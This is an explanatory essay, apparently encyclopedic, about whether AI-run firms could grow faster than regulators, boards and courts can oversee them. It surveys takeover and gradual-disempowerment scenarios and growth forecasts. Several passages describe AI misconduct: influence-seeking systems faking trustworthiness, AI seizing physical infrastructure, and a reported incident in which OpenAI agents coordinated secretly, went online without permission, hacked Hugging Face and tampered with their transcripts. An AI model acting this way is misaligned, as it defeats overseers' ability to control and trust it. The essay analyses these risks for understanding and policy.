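# Automated economies outgrowing human oversight within a few years

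## What it means for an economy to outgrow its overseers

Oversight of an economy is people's ability to see what firms are doing, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. Boards, auditors, regulators, courts and others share this work, mostly on slow schedules of quarterly meetings, annual audits and occasional inspections. Those schedules suit an economy that takes a generation to double in size, but some researchers think artificial intelligence could make an economy grow much faster. In an automated firm, AI systems would make most of the operating decisions and machines would do most of the work, so the firm could grow without hiring anyone. If automated firms could also build the robots and factories for more automated firms, each increase in physical production would make further increases possible, which these researchers call an industrial explosion. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial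 Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates from US industrial accounts that the output of a fully automated economy could double roughly every year. The fear is that within a few years people could no longer follow such an economy, and so could no longer correct it.

In an invented example, a company makes industrial pumps at four plants in Ohio. AI systems set its prices, choose its suppliers, draw up its contracts and schedule the robots on the floor. It has nineteen human employees, most of whom deal with insurers, visitors and the county. Its suppliers and customers are mostly automated firms, and the customers want pumps for the factories they are building. The company pays almost no dividend and spends its earnings on more robots and plants, doubling every year.

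One January the pump company's purchasing system switches to a cheaper sealing compound, which another automated firm has begun to sell. The compound gives off a harmful vapour when a pump runs hot. The company lists it correctly in its annual filing to the safety regulator. An inspector opens the filing the next January, recognises the problem and orders a halt the same week. But the filing describes a company with four plants, and the company now has eight, so the order names only half of them. The firm that makes the compound has also doubled in size and found other buyers. If the pump company had grown by 2% that year, as an ordinary manufacturer might, the same order would have covered nearly all of its production.

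### Who oversees an economy today

No single body watches the whole economy. Seven kinds of overseer each see a part, and their powers differ a good deal.

| Overseer | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Owners and boards | Management's reports, usually every quarter, and whatever else they think to ask for | Almost anything the firm does, if need be by dismissing the managers |
| Auditors | The annual accounts and samples of the records behind them | Nothing directly; they can refuse to endorse the accounts, which alarms lenders and investors |
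| Regulators | Filings, inspections, complaints, accident reports | Products, plants or practices within their remit, through fines, recalls and the loss of a licence |
| Courts | Whatever a party brings before them | Specific conduct, by injunction; they can also award damages or wind a company up |
| Statistical agencies | Totals by industry, from surveys and tax records | Nothing; they inform people who can |
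| Lenders | Accounts, collateral, and whether the borrower keeps to the terms of the loan | New borrowing; after a breach, they can call the loan in |
| Markets (customers, suppliers, investors) | Prices, quality, published reports | Nothing by order; they can take their money or custom elsewhere |

Boards have the widest powers on this list, but they depend heavily on what managers choose to tell them. Courts can be very forceful, but they never start a case themselves. Statistical agencies cover every industry, but their data can be too coarse to show what people want to know. The US national accounts, for instance, have no separate line for investment in AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, therefore estimates how much AI adds to growth by adding up software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusting for imports.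 All of those categories include spending unrelated to AI.

Most of the evidence in the middle column comes from the company itself, and in the pump company AI systems would write nearly all of it. The company would also depend less on some overseers than firms do now. Lenders have power over borrowers, for example, but a company that pays for its expansion out of its own earnings does not have to borrow.

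### Doubling time, oversight lag and growth during the lag

Two quantities describe how far behind the inspector was. The doubling time, T, is how long something takes to double at its present rate of growth. For a quantity that grows by a fraction g each year, T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, so growth of 2% a year gives a doubling time of 35 years. The oversight lag, L, is the time from an event in the economy to an overseer's effective response. It includes the time needed to record and report the event, read the report, decide what to do, give any legally required notice, and carry out the decision.

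If the quantity has size X when the event happens and goes on doubling every T years, its size after t years is X · 2^(t/T). The overseer acts at t = L. So by the time the response takes effect, the thing has become larger by a factor of

2^(L/T).

This factor is the growth during the lag. With a lag of one year, an economy that grows 2% a year is 2% larger when the overseer acts, since 2^(1/35) is about 1.02. An economy that doubles yearly is twice as large. Other lags and growth rates give the following multiples of the original size:

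| Oversight lag | Doubling in 35 years | Doubling in 5 years | Doubling in 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.002 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| 3 months | 1.005 | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| 1 year | 1.02 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 3 years | 1.06 | 1.52 | 8 |

The same calculation applies to rival countries. Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival, which is 2^(2/1).

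Growth during the lag depends only on the ratio of L to T, so if the doubling time falls by some proportion, the lag has to fall by the same proportion to keep that growth unchanged. To act when the pump company was only 2% larger, as it could with an ordinary manufacturer, the regulator would have to cut its lag from a year to about ten days.

Some legal procedures take longer than that before anyone makes a decision. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. In 2020, although the FDA was trying to hurry, the key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine came almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, and the notice rule may be part of the reason. An economy that doubles yearly would grow by about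 3% in those 15 days alone.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that faster technology has the same effect as slower people and institutions. In their thought experiment, a century of change in ten years would be like a century at the normal pace during which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would probably have been different and much riskier. This is a reason to doubt that an overseer can always shorten the lag without making worse decisions, since L includes the time people need to think and change their minds as well as paperwork.

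The formula is limited because it assumes steady growth and measures only size. A company that doubles by building copies of a plant the inspector already knows is easier to judge than one that stays the same size and changes every process. Many young companies have doubled year after year without causing concern because their regulators, lenders and customers were much bigger. Short doubling times become worrying when they apply to a large part of the economy and the overseers' staff and budgets do not grow with it. Size can also understate the problem, since a mistake can spread through contracts and copied designs faster than the firm that made it grows.

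### Three things the scenario joins

The story of the pump company combines fast growth, firms with few people, and overseers who fall behind. Any of these can occur without the others, though they are easy to confuse.

An economy could grow fast while many people still work in its factories and see what happens there. Binder expects that the early years of a robot boom could well draw more people into factories, because investors would be bidding for every machine and construction worker they could find.

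A firm with few people doesn't have to grow either. A handful of operators can run a hydroelectric dam that has had the same capacity for fifty years, and its inspectors have no trouble keeping up. An automated manufacturer that paid all its profits to shareholders would also stay about the same size.

Overseers can fall behind even when the economy is growing at a normal pace and firms employ many people, as happened in the United States before the 2008 financial crisis. The American insurer AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, and its supervisors grasped the scale of these sales only when the company was close to collapse.

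The combination is worse than its parts because people inside firms now both limit expansion and act as informal overseers. As Binder observes, there is little point in building more factories today when there are no workers to staff them, and about four-fifths of what the US economy produces goes to consumption. Employees also notice a strange smell, refuse an order or ring a journalist. A firm that replaced them would remove both the limit on expansion and this informal oversight. That would shorten T, and it could lengthen L, because problems that an employee might have reported in a week would go unreported until the annual filing.

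### Where things stand in late 2026

Official figures show the American economy growing within its historical range. Real GDP, which is output adjusted for inflation, rose at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). BEA had first estimated 3.4%, and the AI build-out was one reason for the revision, Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Even at 4.3% a year, the economy would take about 16 years to double, and growth had not exceeded 2.5% in any of the previous three quarters. Forecasters' running estimates in late November pointed to 2.9% for the next quarter, as Chinn (2026) noted in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP*. Output per hour worked in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according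 to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It has also grown by an average of 2.1% a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). However, the same release shows that workers' share of output fell to 52.9% in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Soto and colleagues interpret the evidence up to July as a building phase, with limited signs so far of a broad change in output or jobs. Inside the leading AI companies, however, AI already does much of the work, and Binder writes that researchers have largely stopped writing their own code.

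People draw different conclusions from these facts. Some expect automated firms to escape human control, because competition would push owners to hand over decisions to AI and reinvest profits faster than any outsider could check. Others expect growth to stay slow enough to oversee, because some necessary tasks will remain slow and hold back everything that depends on them. A third group thinks growth may be fast but expects oversight to keep pace, because auditors and regulators can use AI too.

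## The case that automated firms would slip out of human control

People who expect automated firms to escape human control mostly don't picture a revolt. They picture owners and managers handing over decisions a few at a time, each for a sensible business reason, until nobody can take them back. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Firms that remove slow human steps take business from firms that keep them, so most firms end up removing them.
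2. Automated firms come to trade mainly with each other.
3. Their output grows faster than anyone can review it.
4. People come to depend on these firms, so stopping them becomes very costly.
5. So people keep formal authority over the firms, in the form of shares, board seats and laws, but lose the real kind.

Facts about firms and economies could prove the four premises wrong. Evidence from companies can show whether removing people is profitable, and whom automated firms prefer to deal with. Whether output outruns review depends on how fast automated production can double, how late information reaches overseers, and how well people can check work they didn't do. The premise about dependence is harder to test in advance because it concerns how much hardship people would accept to shut something down. The conclusion also depends on what counts as real authority, which is partly a matter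 of definition.

### Christiano's two failures

Much of this argument goes back to *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI. Christiano thought a catastrophe would probably not take the form of a sudden attack by a malicious AI, and described two other forms it could take.

In one scenario, AI makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. An AI system that can try thousands of strategies and quickly see which work will do well at raising profits or reducing reported crimes. It will do less well at serving customers or preventing crime, because nobody can score those goals quickly and reliably. Christiano gives the example that it is easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their effective control over resources, which applies directly to the owners of automated firms.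 The pump company's shareholders could see that their shares had doubled in value, but they would find it much harder to tell whether they could still close a plant. Christiano expects people to notice such gaps and correct the measures for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning to correct. Countries that slowed down would fall behind. And because people really would be getting richer, even well-informed observers might not agree that anything had gone wrong.

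The other failure involves AI systems that try to expand their own influence. Developers train an AI system by adjusting it towards whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that wanted influence would try to score well in order to be given more responsibility. An untrustworthy system would therefore do best by looking trustworthy. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he thinks developers might instil roughly the right goals before a system is clever enough to fake them, because training changes it gradually.

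If influence-seeking systems did spread through the economy, the danger would come once people could no longer recover from many of them failing at the same time, perhaps during a war or a cyberattack. People could also lose control quietly. Christiano imagines military leaders who still have "nominal authority" but find that their automated institutions do not follow an order they issue.

### The production web

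Christiano wrote little about how companies would get into this position. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes the steps in a story about a group of companies called the production web. Critch credits the idea of companies that run without people to the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote about an "ascended economy" in 2016.

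In Critch's story, software companies sell an AI management assistant that reads a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software direct their staff, and firms that refuse to use it fall behind. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, retell the story one department at a time. The firm automates purchasing first. An algorithm suggests prices and suppliers, and after a while the firm lets it place the orders. Automated scheduling then takes over production, and other systems handle shipping and customer enquiries. Managers still supervise these systems, but the purchasing system places hundreds of orders while they review the first batch. They can't slow it down, because their competitors' systems respond to the market immediately. So the firm automates management as well, though nobody there planned to run it without people.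 People may still do physical work, following instructions that the management system sends to their phones, until robots can replace them.

The same pressure changes whom the firm deals with. Grey and Segerie give the example of a steel manufacturer whose purchasing system requests iron ore prices from hundreds of suppliers. Suppliers with automated sales systems answer within seconds, while the others take hours or days because someone has to check the stock and consult a manager. Within months the steel company buys only from automated suppliers. Critch follows this pattern through materials, property, construction and utilities to "precision manufacturing" companies, whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, electricity and space. Together these companies can produce everything they need to keep running.

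Oversight fails at about this stage. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and auditors lose the paper trail. Regulators can't work out how the companies produce so much so cheaply. Directors can no longer tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawsuits don't help much, because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers and consumers are getting cheap goods. By the time people agree that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

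Critch tells four versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep up with the companies, and regulators demand more detailed reports, but some countries attract the companies with looser rules, and the stricter countries give way or decline. In the fastest version, soon after the first year, new factories that build factories are each producing five more factories a day. Firms face the same pressure to produce in all four versions, and Critch argues that this matters more than who takes which step. Similarly, if one of a group of friends walking to a restaurant wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Correcting or closing a single AI system or company would therefore not be enough to keep automated firms under human control.

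However, one author wrote all four stories and assumed strong competition in each, so their agreement doesn't show that real economies would end up in the same place.

The more human steps slow a firm down, the faster it loses ground to competitors that have removed them. Suppose two groups of firms start out equal in size, and the group that has removed human approval doubles every year. If human approval cuts the other group's growth to 80% a year, that group still has 37% of the combined output after five years. If it cuts growth to 20% a year, the share falls to 7%. So firms could keep some human steps for quite a while, as long as those steps slowed growth only a little.

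The law can protect human steps too. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a later paper that retells the production web, gives the example of the FDA, which enforces testing and record-keeping against harms that no individual could notice, such as traces of lead in food. Critch and Russell hope that regulators could do something similar for algorithms. Grey and Segerie expect national rules on automated firms to fail, because the firms could move to a country with looser ones. They expect treaties to fail as well, because any country that cheated would gain market share. A rule that applied to everything sold in a country would be harder to escape, since a firm that moved abroad would still want its old customers. But losing those customers would matter much less if automated firms came to sell mainly to each other, so the premise about trade supports the premise about competition.

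In these stories, the process is hard to reverse because people come to depend on the automated firms. Critch and Russell compare automated industry to the fossil fuel industry, which people now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate. They also mention ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees. Their example of a failure that people did reverse is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. That was comparatively easy to repair because nobody had to rebuild anything physical or go without food in the meantime. In one of Critch's versions, governments can't shut the production web down without a civil war against the companies and the people who rely on them.

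Still, dependence on an industry has not stopped governments from changing how it works. Governments took the lead out of petrol while drivers depended on the fuel. Dependence is more likely to prevent a complete shutdown than smaller corrections, and overseers mostly need to make smaller corrections.

### Why companies have needed people

The production web is a story about how companies might stop answering to people. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that companies and governments have answered to people until now partly because of explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice. The other reason is that they have needed people in order to function, which has kept them roughly in line with what people want even when nobody was steering them. A factory that needs workers has to offer wages and conditions they will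 accept, and other companies make money by supplying what the workers want to buy with those wages.

This loop weakens when machines can do the work better or more cheaply. The pump company spends its revenue on robots, electricity and sealing compound, and its suppliers do much the same. A growing share of what the economy makes then goes to expanding companies instead of households. People can still choose what to buy, but their choices have less effect on what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this requires no sudden jump in AI ability and no plan by any AI to seize power. The recent fall in American workers' share of output is consistent with the argument but is not good evidence for it yet, because that share had been drifting down since the early 2000s, long before AI could do much of anyone's job.

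Economic power then feeds into politics. A government that depends on taxes from wages has reason to care whether people have work and are willing to cooperate. If most of its revenue came from automated firms, it would have less reason to care, much as some governments with large oil revenues can ignore their citizens. Automated firms would also have more money to spend on lobbying, and AI systems could produce much of what voters read and watch. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a generally sceptical response to the paper, finds its point about culture persuasive. It argues that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, but that once AI does the work, ideas that are bad for people could spread without weakening the economy. Each of these changes would make the others harder to undo, because a government and a public that had grown used to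 automated firms would be less likely to restrain them.

Pensioners are an awkward case for this argument because most of them no longer work, yet they have plenty of political influence through voting and owning property. A defender can reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that no country has yet tried to sustain a democracy in which almost nobody works.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios including this one, observes that such accounts also take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. If progress stalled halfway, firms would still need people for the remaining work, and those people would keep their bargaining power.

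### What a tempo of a few years adds

Gradual disempowerment could happen quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that it is gradual only by comparison with a sudden takeover. If the process took fifty years, people could watch wages and tax revenues change and try several remedies. Over a few years, they might have time for only one, because technology would speed up more than institutions, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call "asymmetric acceleration".

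In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that a faster industrial explosion would allow AI to overthrow humanity sooner, other things being equal. Many routes to a takeover require AI to control new physical infrastructure. An AI system that exists only in data centres depends on people to supply electricity and replace broken chips, but one that runs mines, power stations and robot factories depends on them much less and could use the factories to make weapons.

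Davidson and Hadshar expect industrial growth to start later than growth in AI ability and to be slower. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it finishes training, whereas building millions of humanoid robots would take years even with a perfect design. If Davidson and Hadshar are right, the AI systems running the first self-expanding factories would already be far more capable than today's, and overseers would face unfamiliar systems and unfamiliar growth at about the same time. But the delay would also give people a few years to find out whether the systems were trustworthy before those systems had much physical power.

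Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automating AI research could make AI abilities grow faster than society can steer them or adapt to them. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Some defences can keep pace, particularly in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders both work at the speed of software. In biology, AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus would spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Inspections and recalls also depend on physical work, because someone has to visit the plant or collect the pumps.

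Chan and colleagues also expect people to lose expertise as they stop doing the research, which would make them less able to spot mistakes even if they still had the right to check the work. The same could happen in a factory whose last engineer retired years ago. The comparison is limited, because a software company can start using an improved AI system almost immediately, while a factory has to wait for construction and machinery. Chan and colleagues say that experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the effects of very capable AI on the rest of the world, and that AI may also speed up safety work.

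The case that automated firms would slip out of human control depends on AI progressing at a moderate speed, slow enough for thousands of companies to reorganise themselves around AI but too fast for their overseers to do the same. Christiano thinks the problems are worse when progress is relatively fast, but also expects that very fast progress would leave AI no time to spread widely. The same failures would then happen inside an AI laboratory.

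### Misaligned and obedient AI

Some versions of the case depend on misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers or owners did not intend. In other versions, every AI system does what its owner asks and people lose control anyway. The two kinds are easy to confuse because they share most of their steps.

Christiano's influence-seekers are clearly misaligned, and so is the AI that Davidson and Hadshar worry about. Critch's production web is closer to these cases than it first appears, because the companies' real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that developers tuned to give good business results, and nobody knows exactly what the companies are aiming at. Some evidence suggests that AI systems can already work together against their owners' wishes. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were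 supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident is much weaker evidence for the patient influence-seeking that Christiano described, in which a system behaves well for years while people give it more responsibility.

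David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that people would lose control even if every AI did exactly as it was told. Mowshowitz also treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers solve alignment, because people would voluntarily give AI systems more and more power.

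The pump company shows how this could happen. Its board reviews large contracts once a month. A rival lets its AI sign contracts immediately and starts winning orders, so the directors tell their own system to stop waiting for their approval. The system warns them that it will make more decisions they would have disliked, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board in the industry does the same, though most would have preferred a rule that made everyone wait. Although no system has disobeyed anyone, the directors now know very little about what their company does.

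But these directors may still be in control. Their system obeys them, so they could order it to explain itself, pay out the profits or sell a plant, and accept slower growth. A single board can't slow the whole industry down, but it couldn't do that before AI either. The people who lose most in this version are those who own nothing and can no longer sell their labour. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes a similar view, holding that the most convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misalignment or end with power concentrated among a few humans. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post reads Kulveit and colleagues as making a stronger claim, that people would lose power even if everyone had an obedient AI to represent them and kept control of their own assets. The commenter doesn't believe it, and the pump company example suggests why. Defenders of the stronger claim need to explain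 what would stop such people from using their AI systems to negotiate the slower pace they all wanted.

If only misaligned AI systems could cause humans to lose control, better alignment methods would prevent it, and owners would have good reason to pay for them. If obedient systems could cause it too, firms or governments would also have to agree to limit competition, which no single owner could do alone. Critch thinks both kinds of measure are probably necessary. One would ensure that AI systems strongly prefer not to marginalise people, and the other would reduce competitive pressure to a "tolerable level", though Critch says someone still has to work out what that level is in each industry.

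## The case that growth will stay slow enough to oversee

Economists who doubt the production web scenario usually start from the economic record, in which no firm has grown nearly as fast as the scenario assumes. The blog post *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), which summarises an essay by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, notes that average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time, and none of them changed the long-run rate. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but people's productivity has risen far less. If AI turned out to be another such invention, overseers would face no faster growth than they do now.

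Jones expects AI to keep improving very quickly, but argues that the tasks it cannot yet do will delay the large gains.

### Why the slowest task sets the pace

Economists use the term "weak link" for a necessary task that stays slow. The idea comes partly from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle. The other parts, however good, could not make up for it.

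Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea to a whole economy. In a simplified form, their production function is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)).

Y is total output, Y₁ is how much of task 1 the economy gets done, and likewise for the other tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can make up for less of one task with more of another. At σ = 0.3, if a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, firms increase their relative use of it by only about 3%. When σ is below one, tasks are complements, meaning the economy needs some of each. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is then negative, so as Y₁ grows, its term shrinks towards zero while the other terms remain.

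With two tasks and σ = 0.5, the function becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If the economy does 2 units of each task, output is 1. Raising Y₁ to 200 increases output to only 1.98, and no amount of Y₁ can raise it above 2.

In the strictest case, σ falls to zero and tasks combine in fixed proportions. For example, a pump factory might have 100 workers and 100 tasks, where every pump needs each task once and each worker does one task ten times a day. The factory makes ten pumps a day. If software takes over two of the tasks at no cost and the two freed workers leave, the factory still makes ten pumps, because the other 98 work no faster. If the two workers help with the remaining 98 tasks instead, it makes about 10.2.

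More generally, L workers spread evenly over N tasks put L/N workers on each. If a share s of the tasks becomes free, the same workers cover only (1−s)N tasks, so each task gets L/((1−s)N) workers. Output is therefore larger by a factor of

1/(1−s).

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. Free and unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, making the country about 2% richer.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate the gain when σ is above zero and nobody changes jobs. It is (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is the share of GDP currently spent on the tasks that become free. Their preferred value of σ is 0.3.

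| Share that becomes free | Output multiplies by (nobody moves, σ = 0.3) | Output multiplies by (workers move, σ near 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 |

Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, makes up roughly a third of GDP. Even perfect, free AI for all of this work would raise output by less than a fifth, assuming that everyone who used to do it stays idle. If they could all do the remaining jobs equally well, and people were the only scarce input, output would rise by half. Spread over twenty years, that would add about two percentage points to annual growth, and the economy would double roughly every 17 years, a pace most regulators could probably cope with.

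The bottom rows of the table give less reason to expect slow growth. Going from 90% to 99% of tasks automated multiplies output by ten when workers move to the tasks left, so weak links restrain growth only while a fair number of them remain. Binder's estimate that an economy could double in about a year is for an economy without any weak links.

### What past automation suggests

The best evidence in Jones and Tonetti's paper that σ is below one concerns computers. A modern chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of income that American businesses pay for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use grew, as one would expect if more computing could not stand in for other things. Jones and Tonetti also argue that σ can be no higher than the elasticity between capital and labour, and they cite a review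 of many studies that puts this elasticity at about 0.3. Some recent studies put it higher, at 0.4 to 0.7.

Jones and Tonetti then reconstruct how automation has contributed to American growth since 1950. In their model, a firm gives a task to machines as soon as machines can do it as cheaply as people. The switch itself gains nothing, because the two cost the same at that moment. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep getting better at the task and people mostly do not. For example, they write that a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix today than in 1950.

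No official statistics record what share of tasks machines did in each decade, so the researchers asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over time. Its answers imply that machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

They also assume that the tasks firms automate next have, on average, labour costs at least as high as those of the tasks people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at things people find hard, such as complex mathematics, and to struggle with things people do without thinking, such as walking.

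On these assumptions, machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already had, the sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then. This supports the weak-link view, because better machines seem to have raised productivity only a little until firms could use them for more tasks.

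The weakest part of this evidence is the dating. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the 3.6-point gap shrinks to 0.1. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's estimates the "weak link" in their results. ChatGPT's list also contains only tasks that existed throughout the period, so the method has trouble with work that nobody did in 1950.

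### Simulating the next fifty years

Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to simulate the future. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. This loop speeds up growth, but weak links slow it down.

The simulations also allow for ideas becoming harder to find. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the productivity of American research halves every 13 years. The country therefore has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate. In Jones and Tonetti's model, once the stock of ideas has doubled, research spending must be eight times larger to keep ideas growing at the same percentage rate.

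If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its present trend. In the fast simulation, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The model no longer describes anything real at that point, but growth would be extreme well before then.

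These figures come from the version dated 29 March 2026, which Jones and Tonetti label preliminary. In January they had put the gap between machines and people across the industries they studied at 5 points or more, compared with 3 in March, and income in 2060 at 19% above trend, compared with 13%. Growth in the fast simulation has since increased, reaching 13% in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a set of slides for a talk in May. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post that expects robots to remove most human weak links by about 2030, dates the 13% to 2040.

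At 13% growth, the economy would double in less than six years, compared with one year for the pump company. Growth would also rise gradually over a decade or more, giving overseers time to notice and adapt. The slow simulation fits the record better so far, because the fast one starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, well above the US average since then.

The slow simulation is less reassuring than it looks. In it, Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the distant future: that machines eventually do everything, that people always do a few per cent of tasks, and something in between. Growth eventually explodes under one assumption and becomes very slow under another, but the three paths look the same for about 75 years. A regulator could therefore learn little from decades of ordinary growth figures about whether the last weak links were going to disappear.

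The simulations also base the speed of automation largely on history, and people disagree about whether AI will follow the same pattern. The literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes an economic model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. A common reply is that physical work will be much harder to automate than office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) illustrates this with a scenario in which machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. But the scenario assumes that an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work, and that computing capacity grows by only 22% a year. If capacity doubled every year, the delay would shrink from about 80 years to 23.

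### What economists and AI experts forecast

Other economists reach similar conclusions without simulating fifty years. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points. Even the higher figure would leave growth within its normal range.

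*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey on the question. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it covered 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the public. Respondents estimated the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast the economy both overall and assuming rapid progress.

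*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey of the same name, describes two of these scenarios. In the moderate one, AI can run semi-autonomous laboratories and complete coding jobs that would take a person five days, while robots can do basic household tasks. In the rapid one, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. On average, the economists surveyed gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%, leaving 39% for slow progress.

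The median forecast in every group was growth of about 2.5% a year, slightly above official projections. If progress was rapid, experts expected about 4%. In that case, the economists' median for 2050 was 3.5%, and they put an 80% chance on growth between 1% and 7%. So economists who imagined factories that could run without people still mostly expected growth the United States has seen before. The last ten-year period with growth above 3.5% was 1992 to 2001.

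Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed less about how fast AI would improve than about how very capable AI would affect the economy. The survey closed before most of this year's advances, but those advances alone would probably not change the economists' minds, because the survey's rapid-progress scenario already included them.

These numbers may be heavily influenced by past growth rates. Several economists wrote that they doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy had ever sustained it. Past growth is a sensible guide for ordinary forecasts, but no economy has had automated factories that could outperform people at nearly every task. People often estimate something unfamiliar by starting from a familiar number and adjusting too little, which psychologists call anchoring.

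In explaining their forecasts, some economists mentioned war, social collapse and existential risk from AI as things that could reduce GDP. Expecting slow growth for these reasons does not mean expecting regulators to keep up.

### Why firms may adopt AI slowly

The economists in the survey also thought that firms would take a long time to put AI to use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this argument at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting people and organisations to use those products. Invention can be very quick, but adoption takes longer because organisations have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

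Electricity is the usual precedent for slow growth. Early factories drove all their machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts, and replacing the engine with an electric motor gained little. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) cites the historian Paul David's research and says that American factories did not complete this change until the 1940s, about sixty years after the first power stations opened.

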